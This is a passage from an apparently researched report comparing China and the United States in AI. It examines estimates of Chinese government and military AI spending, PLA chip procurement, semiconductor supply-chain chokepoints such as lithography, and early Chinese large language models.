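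The most selective group had changed less. MacroPolo found that the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for the 955 researchers who wrote the papers chosen for talks at NeurIPS 2022, roughly the top 2 per cent.

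## How much did the Chinese state and military spend on AI?

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She told her audience at a Washington breakfast to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending." *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk 2018) compared her figures with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon had spent on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI.

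*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), points out that Jamieson mentioned neither research nor government money when she gave her $70 billion estimate, and that her method was not public. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she gave the figures in her speech to put China's hopes for a $150 billion AI industry "into perspective", so she may have meant everything that Chinese companies, cities and ministries paid for AI. But MIT Technology Review found the $70 billion circulating in Washington as a forecast of Chinese government spending. Two writers in *The Hill* compared it with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to put into AI research in 2020, although one figure covered a whole country and the other a single government department.

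The 2017 AI plan set an output target of $150 billion for 2030, which some readers also mistook for a budget. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that President Xi had "set aside $150 billion in government funding".

### Why an announced fund is not annual research spending

In May 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for AI. Some commentators compared it with US federal spending on AI research, which made it look as if one Chinese city was outspending the federal government.

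Tianjin had announced a guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that buys stakes in companies. Such a fund usually works like this:

1. A ministry, province or city announces a target size and pledges a small part of the money itself.
2. The fund's managers try to raise the rest from private investors, large companies and state-owned firms.
3. They buy shares in companies, typically over a period of up to ten years.
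4. If the companies do well, the government caps its own return and leaves the rest of the profit to the other investors. If the companies fail, the government loses its money along with everyone else.

*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gave four reasons why Tianjin's $15 billion was not comparable with a federal research budget. It was not an annual figure, it was not mainly for research, it did not come from the central government, and nobody had spent it. A company that sells shares to a guidance fund can use the money for marketing or cleaning its offices. Tianjin's fund also concentrated on robotics rather than AI, and reserved 30 per cent of its money for smart manufacturing and modernising older industries.

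By late 2018, guidance funds as a whole had raised at most about a third of their targets. If Tianjin raised the same share, it would have roughly $5 billion, or $500 million a year over ten years. Only part of that would go to AI, and less still to research.

Some targets were hardly plausible. Hubei province's Yangtze River Industry Fund aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, almost a third of the province's annual economic output. Shanghai announced an AI fund of about $15 billion in 2018, but the fund had only a tenth of that when it started work a year later. Nationwide, CSET counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020 with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion). They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 per cent of that target. Yifan Wei and two colleagues later found a similar gap between the funds' targets and the capital they obtained.

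Even so, 43 per cent of the target was a large sum. The Washington think tank ITIF (2019) argued that the $530 billion raised by late 2018 already gave Chinese governments a "massive vehicle" for subsidising technology companies. But local governments had set up most of the funds to support infrastructure and local industry. The rules also gave managers little reward for backing a risky start-up that succeeded, so they often put money into established companies or industrial parks. Luong, Arnold and Murphy, also at CSET, concluded that guidance funds were "no silver bullet" but that Americans should not dismiss them.

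Acharya and Arnold roughly estimated how much of this money reached AI. They found 48 large funds that seemed to cover AI or other advanced technologies, with targets totalling $628 billion. If the funds had raised a third of that and invested a fifth of it each year, as China's national chip fund did, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold assumed that between 5 and 20 per cent of this went to AI, which gives $2–8 billion. They made generous assumptions at each step and suspected the true figure was lower. Colvin and colleagues put the maximum at about $6 billion, because that was roughly what all venture investors had put into Chinese AI companies that year.

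### An estimate from the national accounts

Acharya and Arnold's main estimate covered government-funded research and development. No Chinese budget had a line for AI, so they multiplied the finance ministry's 2018 totals by the share of research that seemed to concern AI.

The estimate for basic research was based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning" found 1,268 AI grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the foundation's grants by value. Under the foundation's own categories, AI made up 1.2 per cent of its main programme, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. The estimate therefore used a range of 1 to 3 per cent for AI's share.

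Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share of applied research and development funding from the National Key R&D Programs, through which the government invites proposals for practical projects. They examined 40 funding calls describing 594 sub-projects. Their strict count included the 22 sub-projects that explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a related method. Their generous count also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot", which raised the total to 85. The calls did not give the value of each sub-project, so they divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. AI received 3 per cent of the funding on the strict count and 13 per cent on the generous one. They cut the higher figure to 10 per cent because much of the robotics money probably went on hardware.

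Estimating military research spending required more guesswork. The finance ministry had left 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) of its science and technology spending unexplained. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of this might be military, that about 60 per cent of it was for research and development, and that the armed forces spent between 1 and 10 per cent of that portion on AI.

| Type of research | Total, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending | Certainty claimed |
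|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Military | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| **All** | | | **$2.0–8.4 billion** | **Very low** |

The two civilian rows add up to between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion. About 95 per cent of that is applied and experimental work, so the result depends mostly on the assumption that the Key Programs were typical of all such research in China. The calls that Acharya and Arnold examined were worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4 per cent of the total the calls were used to represent. Most of the calls dated from 2019, although the estimate was for 2018.

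Acharya and Arnold asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of their figures. They had low to moderate confidence that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research, but moderate to high confidence that much larger estimates were wrong. The evidence supports the second judgement. If Jamieson's figures had described public research, steady growth from $12 billion to $70 billion would have meant spending about $22 billion in 2018. That is a third of the $63 billion that China reported for all public civilian research, which also covered aircraft, medicines, energy and much else. Officials also had little reason to hide civilian spending, since Beijing was pressing them to raise it.

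Adjusting for purchasing power would make the Chinese effort look larger. Acharya and Arnold converted yuan into dollars at about the market rate, but a yuan buys more in China than that rate suggests, especially when spent on researchers' salaries. Even if the adjustment raised the real value of the research by half, the top of their range would be about $13 billion.

For comparison, Acharya and Arnold cited US plans to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on Pentagon AI research in fiscal 2020. They concluded that China was probably not dramatically outspending the United States. They also found that only a small fraction of China's spending went to basic research, which fits the sceptics' view that Chinese researchers mostly applied existing methods.

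### Counting only what is comparable

Two months later, Colvin and colleagues published a figure of $138 million for 2018. They asked a narrower question: how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with US federal spending on civilian AI research. They counted only money that came from the central government, went mainly to AI, went mainly to research and was likely to materialise.

Colvin and colleagues also used the US government's definition of AI research, which leaves out projects that belong mainly to another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. This excluded many projects that Chinese officials had labelled as AI. A keyword search of the Key Programs found 61 possible projects, but after reading the descriptions, the researchers classed only 11 as mainly AI.

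Their total has three parts:

- $32 million came from the Natural Science Foundation, about 1 per cent of the grants they examined. They considered only this part fully comparable.
- $24 million came from the Key Programs, or 0.7 per cent of the money they examined. Local governments may have paid for some of it.
- $82 million came from a national "megaproject" on AI, 10 of whose 16 research tasks met the American definition. This was a budget for several years, and the government had not said how it would divide the money.

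The equivalent US request for fiscal 2020 was $654 million, almost five times the Chinese figure. But the Chinese figure covered only the foundation and the Key Programs, which accounted for about 10 per cent of China's public civilian research, and Colvin and colleagues had no comparable data on the rest. They had also chosen programmes known to fund AI, so they could not assume that the others spent the same share on it. They concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total.

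The lower end of CSET's civilian range is 12 times Colvin and colleagues' figure, and the upper end is 41 times. Most of the gap arises because Acharya and Arnold applied their percentages to all public research, while Colvin and colleagues added up only what they had found. Much of the rest comes from their different definitions of AI. Using Colvin and colleagues' shares of 1 and 0.7 per cent in CSET's calculation gives a national civilian total of a little under $500 million. They would reject that calculation, but it shows how much the estimate depends on whether a smart factory counts as AI.

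Both studies conclude that announced funds should not be treated as research budgets. CSET set a ceiling for total spending, but Colvin and colleagues thought the data too poor to set one. They did find that AI made up a smaller share of the programmes both studies examined than CSET had found, which makes a total of tens of billions even harder to believe.

### What Chinese officers expected from AI

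Officers' writings, like military spending, are a sign of how seriously an army takes a technology. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese military journals, official plans and technical papers. Since the 1990s, strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had prepared for "informatized" war, which depends on sensors, communications and precision weapons. Kania found that they now expected war to become "intelligentized", with AI critical to military power. Some predicted a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

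Much of this thinking came from studying the United States. Chinese officers followed American projects closely and feared a "generational gap" would open between the two militaries. They also looked for ways around American strengths, and Kania thought the PLA might use drone swarms to overwhelm the defences of aircraft carriers. She urged the US military to recognise the PLA as a "true peer competitor".

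Kania's evidence was about ambitions more than capabilities, as she acknowledged. In 2017 China still lagged behind the United States in the most advanced research, and the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy. She warned that its officers probably disagreed with one another. In her testimony *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she added that the PLA was struggling to find skilled people, manage its data and adapt its organisation.

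### What the Chinese military bought

Purchase records are better evidence of what an army is doing. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), another CSET study, collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state-owned defence firms had published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. A search for 14 keywords, including "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 possible AI contracts. The researchers read the descriptions and removed 180, such as one for semi-automated blasting equipment. That left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public contracts.

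| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 121 | A $900,000 order for "drone swarm targets" |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | Software to process text in foreign languages |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | A $275,000 "intelligent packaging system" for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | A $160,000 drone for jamming enemy signals |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for naval aviators |
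| Command and control | 15 | Decision-making software for battalion and company commanders |
| Target recognition | 14 | Software to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | |

Many of these purchases were routine. The command software that Fedasiuk and colleagues could identify seemed to support human decisions rather than replace them. Several of the more ambitious purchases were for underwater vehicles and for equipment to jam American sensors and communications. From these, they concluded that the PLA hoped to weaken the US Navy's undersea advantage.

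The contracts were small. The 205 with a stated price totalled about $49 million and averaged roughly $240,000. To estimate total spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues started with China's official defence budget of $209 billion for 2021 and assumed that 41 per cent of it ($86 billion) went on equipment. If 1.9 per cent of that was for AI, the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year. They called this a floor, because the largest projects were probably secret and the estimate excluded research spending.

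This lower bound could be too high, because it treats AI's share of the number of contracts, 1.9 per cent, as its share of the money. A warship costs far more than a piece of translation software, so AI's share of the money could be much smaller. If all 343 contracts were of average value, they would come to about $120 million a year. But AI accounted for 5 per cent of the public contracts awarded by the PLA's five main branches, and applying that share to the equipment budget would give $4.3 billion. The public records can therefore support a wide range of totals, depending on which contracts one takes as typical.

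Fedasiuk and colleagues gave a range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, using CSET's earlier maximum as the top, and concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was "likely on par" with American spending. But the $1.6 billion was for equipment and the $2.7 billion for research, so the two figures are not the ends of one range.

The American figures also depend on what one includes. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite estimates that the Pentagon spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020 and another $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for such systems, so the fairer American total is $2.5–4.8 billion, more than the Chinese estimate. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported that the two militaries seemed to be spending about the same. According to CSET's summary, the South China Morning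 Post said that China could be investing more than the United States.

Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 PLA suppliers, of which 22, or 8 per cent, were on American lists that restrict exports or investment. Most suppliers were private companies, and many were young and small, which helps explain why so few had come to the US government's attention. Some sold the PLA foreign equipment, including systems that ran on American-designed chips.

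### Secret budgets and private firms

All these counts may miss the most important spending. About a quarter of the notices in the CSET collection were confidential or secret, and the researchers could say little about their contents. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported a warning from the Center for a New American Security that China's lack of transparency could lead to "strategic surprise" if the country made military breakthroughs in secret.

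This is a good reason to distrust low estimates of military spending, but a much weaker reason to believe the highest ones. If civilian AI research was at the top of CSET's range, $5.7 billion, the military would have had to spend more than $14 billion on AI research for the total to reach $20 billion. That is over half of the $27 billion that Acharya and Arnold thought it might have spent on all research. More money could be hidden outside the science accounts, since the Pentagon believes that China's published defence budget leaves out several large items. Secrecy about spending also matters less than secrecy about results, because a small secret programme could still produce a dangerous weapon.

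Government accounts also leave out what companies spend. Baidu alone was putting billions of dollars into research, and Chinese officials have more influence over private firms than American officials do. Colvin and colleagues excluded even state-owned companies because they saw no way to tell which of the companies' spending the government had caused. But a comparison that includes Chinese companies has to include American ones too, and Acharya and Arnold expected that counting private investment would favour the United States.

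Later research has put the state's investment in companies much higher than Acharya and Arnold's estimate of $2–8 billion for 2018. VoxChina's *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023, with 23 per cent going to AI firms, or about $21 billion a year on average. Much of the difference probably comes from how AI firms are defined, since the researchers relied on China's company register, which identifies 1.4 million businesses as AI firms. Most of these can hardly be developing AI in the usual sense. Still, the figure suggests that the state's role was larger than its research budgets implied.

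That role probably grew after 2018. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the value of Chinese venture capital in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, and private Chinese investors could not make up the difference.

Newer work on the military has focused on what it wants to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The requests are good evidence of the PLA's priorities, but the PLA may end up buying something different or nothing at all.

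## How far behind was China in advanced chips?

Saif Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) put China's most advanced chip production about six years behind the world's best, and even that production depended on foreign machines. Several studies of the chip industry that Khan wrote or co-wrote for CSET in 2020 and 2021 gave the sceptics some of their strongest evidence, because the leading AI systems ran on chips that Chinese companies could buy but not manufacture.

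### How a chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry billions of transistors, tiny switches that turn on and off to perform calculations. Making a chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings.

Designers first decide what the chip should do and lay out its circuits. They use specialised design software because nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, many from the British company Arm.

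A factory then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine adds a thin film and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the photoresist, and an etching machine carves the pattern into the film below. When all the layers are finished, workers cut the wafer into chips, test them and package them in protective cases that connect them to the rest of the computer.

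*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) estimated each country's 2019 share of this work, assigning each company to the country where it had its headquarters.

| Step | Largest shares | China's share | What Chinese companies could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% | Good smartphone chips and some good AI chips, but weak general-purpose processors |
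| Design software | United States 96% | Under 1% | Parts of the job, mostly for older kinds of chip |
| Factory equipment | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% | Some etching and deposition machines, but no advanced lithography |
| Fabrication | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% | Older chips in quantity and very few advanced ones |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% | Competitive with the leaders |

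American companies contributed 39 per cent of the value across the whole supply chain, companies from Japan, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea contributed 53 per cent, and Chinese companies contributed 6 per cent.

These figures cover all chips, including cheap ones for cars and household goods. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States had virtually all the manufacturing capacity for advanced chips. China did best in packaging, which takes a lot of labour and less expertise than the other steps.

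Design software accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the industry's value, but nobody could design an advanced chip without it. Chinese developers of the software employed about 300 engineers, while Synopsys, one of the American leaders, had more than 5,000. The big chipmakers also gave the American developers early access to details of their new manufacturing processes, so Chinese developers started late on every generation.

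China was much stronger in raw materials. It produced about 96 per cent of the world's low-grade gallium, for example. But it had trouble making the refined products that chip factories need, such as photoresists. Japanese companies had about 90 per cent of the photoresist market, and no Chinese company could make the most advanced types.

### Why older chips cost more to use

Engineers call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The names are no longer reliable measurements. Intel's 10 nm chips, for example, were about as good as TSMC's 7 nm ones. Each new node fits roughly twice as many transistors into the same area, and smaller transistors work faster and use less electricity.

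In *AI Chips* (2020), Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET estimated what a factory would charge for one large AI processor at different nodes. The prices below come from TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. The third row is the first divided by the second.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
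| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer, but it holds about six times as many of these processors because each one is smaller. Each processor therefore costs 39 per cent more when made at 16/12 nm.

Electricity adds to the cost difference. Suppose the 5 nm chip draws 300 watts continuously for three years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would use about $790 of electricity, more than three times its purchase price. If the older chip needs twice as much power for the same work, it would use about $1,580. Including the purchase price, the three-year cost would be about $1,030 for the new chip and $1,910 for the old one.

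The assumptions about power are only illustrative, but they suggest that being a few nodes behind roughly doubles the cost of computing. CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* gave a much larger difference, with state-of-the-art chips at least ten times as cost-effective over three years as old ones. But it counted all chips at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so the tenfold difference applied to considerably older chips.

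The type of chip matters as well. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while GPUs and other AI chips do many at once and save transistors by using less precise numbers. Khan and Mann estimated that running the same AI system on older or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. Training a leading system could already cost $100 million, so even a tenfold increase would raise that to $1 billion. A government might pay that much for a weapon it badly wanted, but a company trying dozens of ideas a year could not afford it.

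### What happened to ZTE

In Ding's index, China had 4 per cent of chip production and the United States had 50 per cent. Ding also reported that Chinese factories met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand for chips. Four of the top ten American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, but none of the top ten Chinese ones did. He thought catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

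His American figure includes chips that American companies designed but often had made in Asia. According to Khan, factories in China had about 20 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2020, while factories in the United States had only 10 per cent. But foreign companies owned more than 40 per cent of China's capacity, and much of the rest made older chips. America's manufacturing advantage over China therefore came largely from its allies, above all Taiwan and South Korea.

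In 2018 few people outside the industry paid much attention to such figures, because Chinese companies could import what they needed. Then in April the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not replace its American parts, and DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* recounts that it shut down operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

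The 2018 US export ban on ZTE is good evidence that China depended on American suppliers, although ZTE was not an AI company and the ban covered many products besides advanced chips. Within weeks, a large, profitable company was close to bankruptcy, and neither the Chinese government nor Chinese suppliers could replace the products it had lost.

When Gregory Allen met Chinese officials and executives, the ZTE ban was on many of their minds. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), he listed chips as one of the four weaknesses raised most often in these meetings, along with top talent, technical standards and software platforms. He quoted a November 2018 speech to senior Chinese legislators in which Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the ban a "disaster" and urged China to stop depending on imported high-end chips and basic software.

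Allen also showed how much China's successes relied on American technology. DJI sold 74 per cent of the world's consumer drones, but American content, mainly chips, made up about 35 per cent of the cost of each drone's parts. SenseTime, a leader in face recognition, had 15,000 GPUs and claimed more total computing power than the world's top-ranked supercomputer. China had no major designer or manufacturer of advanced GPUs, so SenseTime must have bought nearly all of them from abroad.

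SenseTime's purchases show how people could agree on the facts about China's hardware and still disagree about its strength. China was strong in the chips its companies used but weak in those it could make, a weakness that mattered much less as long as foreign suppliers kept selling. Allen expected chips to become the main area of strategic competition in AI, apart from military applications, because the most advanced systems increasingly depended on custom chip designs.

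### Lithography and other chokepoints

The CSET studies looked for chokepoints, inputs that advanced chipmaking required and only the United States and its allies could supply. Khan and colleagues found them in design software, some materials and, above all, factory equipment. The worst chokepoint for China was lithography equipment.

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very fine patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands made them. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, and in 2020 it reportedly cost $120 million. The next best are immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light with a longer wavelength. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made these. Khan and colleagues estimated that factories could mass-produce chips down to 7 nm with immersion machines but needed EUV for 5 nm. The Dutch government was already blocking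 EUV sales to China.

China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), said it had built a 90 nm machine and planned to introduce a 28 nm one by 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues were doubtful, because even Chinese factories were not using the 90 nm machines to mass-produce chips. Those factories used SMEE's equipment for packaging, which is much less demanding. Turning a prototype into a reliable factory machine can also take years.

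Chinese subsidies had done little to solve the problem. The government was giving the industry about $15 billion a year. Khan examined an early $12.7 billion in subsidies and found that 82 per cent went to chip designers and factories and only 8 per cent to equipment and materials. The factories spent much of their money on foreign machines, so the subsidies at first made China more dependent on foreign equipment.

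China's best chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm but could make only 6,000 wafers a month, about 0.2 per cent of the world's capacity at 16 nm or below. SMIC planned to raise its capacity to 35,000 wafers a month, or about 1 per cent. Allen had pointed out that Intel and Samsung reached 14 nm in 2014, which is the basis for Khan's six-year gap.

In 2020 CSET predicted that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could keep China from producing state-of-the-art AI chips for "at least a decade". The prediction had already failed by CSET's own definition, which counted 14 nm chips as state of the art, because SMIC was making a few of them. It is more reasonable to read it as a forecast about making competitive chips in large numbers.

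### American chips in the Chinese military

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) tested China's dependence on foreign chips by looking at what its armed forces ordered. Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues searched the same 2020 purchase records he had used in an earlier study of military AI spending. They found 24 public contracts for AI chips and could identify 97 individual chips. Nearly all were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi and made in Taiwan and South Korea. They found no public orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or four other Chinese companies.

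Seven Chinese vendors supplied the 97 chips. None of the vendors was on the American lists that restrict sales to particular buyers, and probably none of the chips needed an export licence.

The sample is small and incomplete. According to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army Warns Report*, only 11 of the contracts stated a quantity, the records did not show whether the chips arrived, and the military had awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts in the same period. The study also missed chips inside finished AI systems that the military bought from companies and universities. For comparison, OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. The purchase records therefore reveal little about how much computing power the PLA had, though they are good evidence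 of what military buyers preferred.

In 2020 the PLA could easily get American chips and had little reason to buy anything worse, so its preference for them did not prove that it needed them. Its purchases after the United States restricted sales are better evidence. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 military and government purchase records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. PLA buyers kept acquiring restricted Nvidia chips for years, often through intermediaries.

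Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Its spokesperson said in The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants permission to sell in China, but it may well be right about the quantity, since most military uses need far fewer chips than a large language model does. Still, some PLA units went to considerable trouble to get Nvidia chips, even though Chinese regulations encourage the armed forces to buy domestic technology. They probably found the Chinese alternatives worse or harder to use.

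### Huawei's designs and SMIC's 7 nm chip

China was much closer to the leaders in design than in manufacturing. Allen reported that Huawei's Kirin 980 and Apple's A12 were the only two smartphone processors in the world made at 7 nm. Khan and colleagues judged Huawei's Ascend 910, a chip for training AI, competitive with those of leading firms. China was weaker in GPUs, partly because they are harder to design than specialised AI chips. Its only significant GPU company, Jingjia Micro, was still making chips at 28 nm and had sales of just $36 million in 2019.

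But TSMC manufactured both of Huawei's chips in Taiwan, and Huawei's designs used circuitry licensed from Arm. Assessments of China based on the Ascend 910 therefore reflected TSMC's manufacturing as well as Huawei's engineering. When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei still had its engineers but no comparable manufacturer for its chips.

In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had made a 7 nm chip for mining bitcoin. The leaders had reached 7 nm in 2018, so by Khan's measure the gap had shrunk from six years to about four. SMIC had done it without EUV, as TSMC had with its own first 7 nm chips. SMIC's success surprised many people, but it was consistent with the CSET studies, which had given 7 nm as the limit for immersion machines.

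The argument was about volume and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). SMIC published neither figure. To print such fine patterns with an immersion machine, a factory has to expose some layers several times, and each extra pass costs money and can introduce errors. Bitcoin chips are also small and simple, so making them is a poor test of whether a factory can make AI chips.

A standard simple formula shows how much size matters. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with *D* defects per square centimetre, the share of chips of area *A* that have none is

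yield = e^(−D × A)

If there were one defect for every two square centimetres (*D* = 0.5), about 90 per cent of 20-square-millimetre chips would be free of defects, but only 5 per cent of 600-square-millimetre chips, the size of a large AI processor. Manufacturers can rescue many imperfect chips by switching off the faulty parts, so the real difference is smaller. Still, SMIC could have been producing small bitcoin chips profitably while unable to make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

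The bitcoin chip was more than the stunt some people took it for, but it did not prove, as others thought, that China had caught up. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a smartphone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, which showed that SMIC could make complex 7 nm chips in commercial quantities, though its costs were still unknown.

### The gap in 2026

Chinese AI chips were still clearly worse than American ones in 2026. The US government authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but in July 2026 FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, called it far more advanced than any competing Chinese chip (FDD 2026). Beijing was pressing companies to use domestic chips but reportedly let Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading AI developers, buy H200s, which supports FDD's assessment.

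A chip somewhat behind the best can still be very useful. IFP, another Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese laboratories with enough H200s could match the performance of the top American AI supercomputers. Training would cost them about 50 per cent more, and running finished models would cost between one and five times as much.

Accounts of Chinese output seem to conflict. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Yet Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) wrote in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred deep ultraviolet machines would "almost certainly" be able to print millions of high-end dies (bare pieces of silicon before packaging) in 2026. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* cited a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei would make millions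 of chips that year.

These accounts are compatible, because Epoch AI was describing only leading-edge chips, and millions of chips can be a small share of a market that has grown enormously. A factory's capacity to print dies also overstates how many finished processors Huawei can make, because some Huawei AI chips use two dies each, some dies may not work, and Huawei may not be able to get the other parts. Fedasiuk and Torres were arguing for tighter controls on lithography machines, which gave them a reason to stress what the existing machines could do.

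Memory had become another serious limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that it does not sit idle waiting for data. Epoch AI lists this memory among the main chokepoints in the global AI chip supply and names its makers as SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Chinese buyers had stockpiled a year's supply ahead of export controls. In 2021 Khan and colleagues thought memory chips were "unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China". They were writing about ordinary memory, which is easier to make, and did not foresee how important high-bandwidth memory would become.

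China's progress in chipmaking equipment was uneven. Yole Group, a market-research firm, found that Chinese companies met more than 30 per cent of the country's needs for deposition, etching and cleaning equipment in 2025, but only around 12 per cent for inspection tools and below 5 per cent for lithography. American Affairs (2026) nevertheless declared that an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment had arrived. That may prove right about etching and deposition, but in lithography SMEE was still far behind ASML and Nikon. Two CSET analysts wrote in the center's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint".

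In 2026, Huawei announced a breakthrough that it said would let it make cutting-edge chips within five years. If it succeeds, China will be making such chips by about 2031, roughly the earliest date consistent with CSET's forecast of "at least a decade". Companies often miss such targets, and the best chips will have improved by then. But Huawei's timetable implies that in 2026 it could not yet make chips as good as the best foreign ones.

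## How good were Chinese AI models?

For years analysts had to judge China's AI by proxies such as chips and papers, because most AI systems did a single job and nobody could sensibly compare a Chinese face-recognition camera with an American translation program. GPT-3 made a more direct comparison possible, because researchers could run hundreds of different tests on it and then run the same tests on its rivals. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and several Chinese laboratories set out to build their own versions.

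### The models of 2021 and 2022

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviews 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. The table lists five of the best known, with GPT-3 for comparison. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. One unit of training compute is a million billion calculations per second for one day. Most of the figures are Ding and Xiao's, but the one for GLM-130B is calculated below.

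| Model | Released | Main developer | Parameters | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 3,650 | Online, but not in China |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei | 207 billion | 796 (doubtful) | None at launch |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion | Unknown | Online |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | Inspur | 245 billion | 4,095 | Online, by application |
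| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Baidu | 260 billion | 3,634 | Online |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | Tsinghua University and Zhipu | 130 billion | About 3,600 | Free download |

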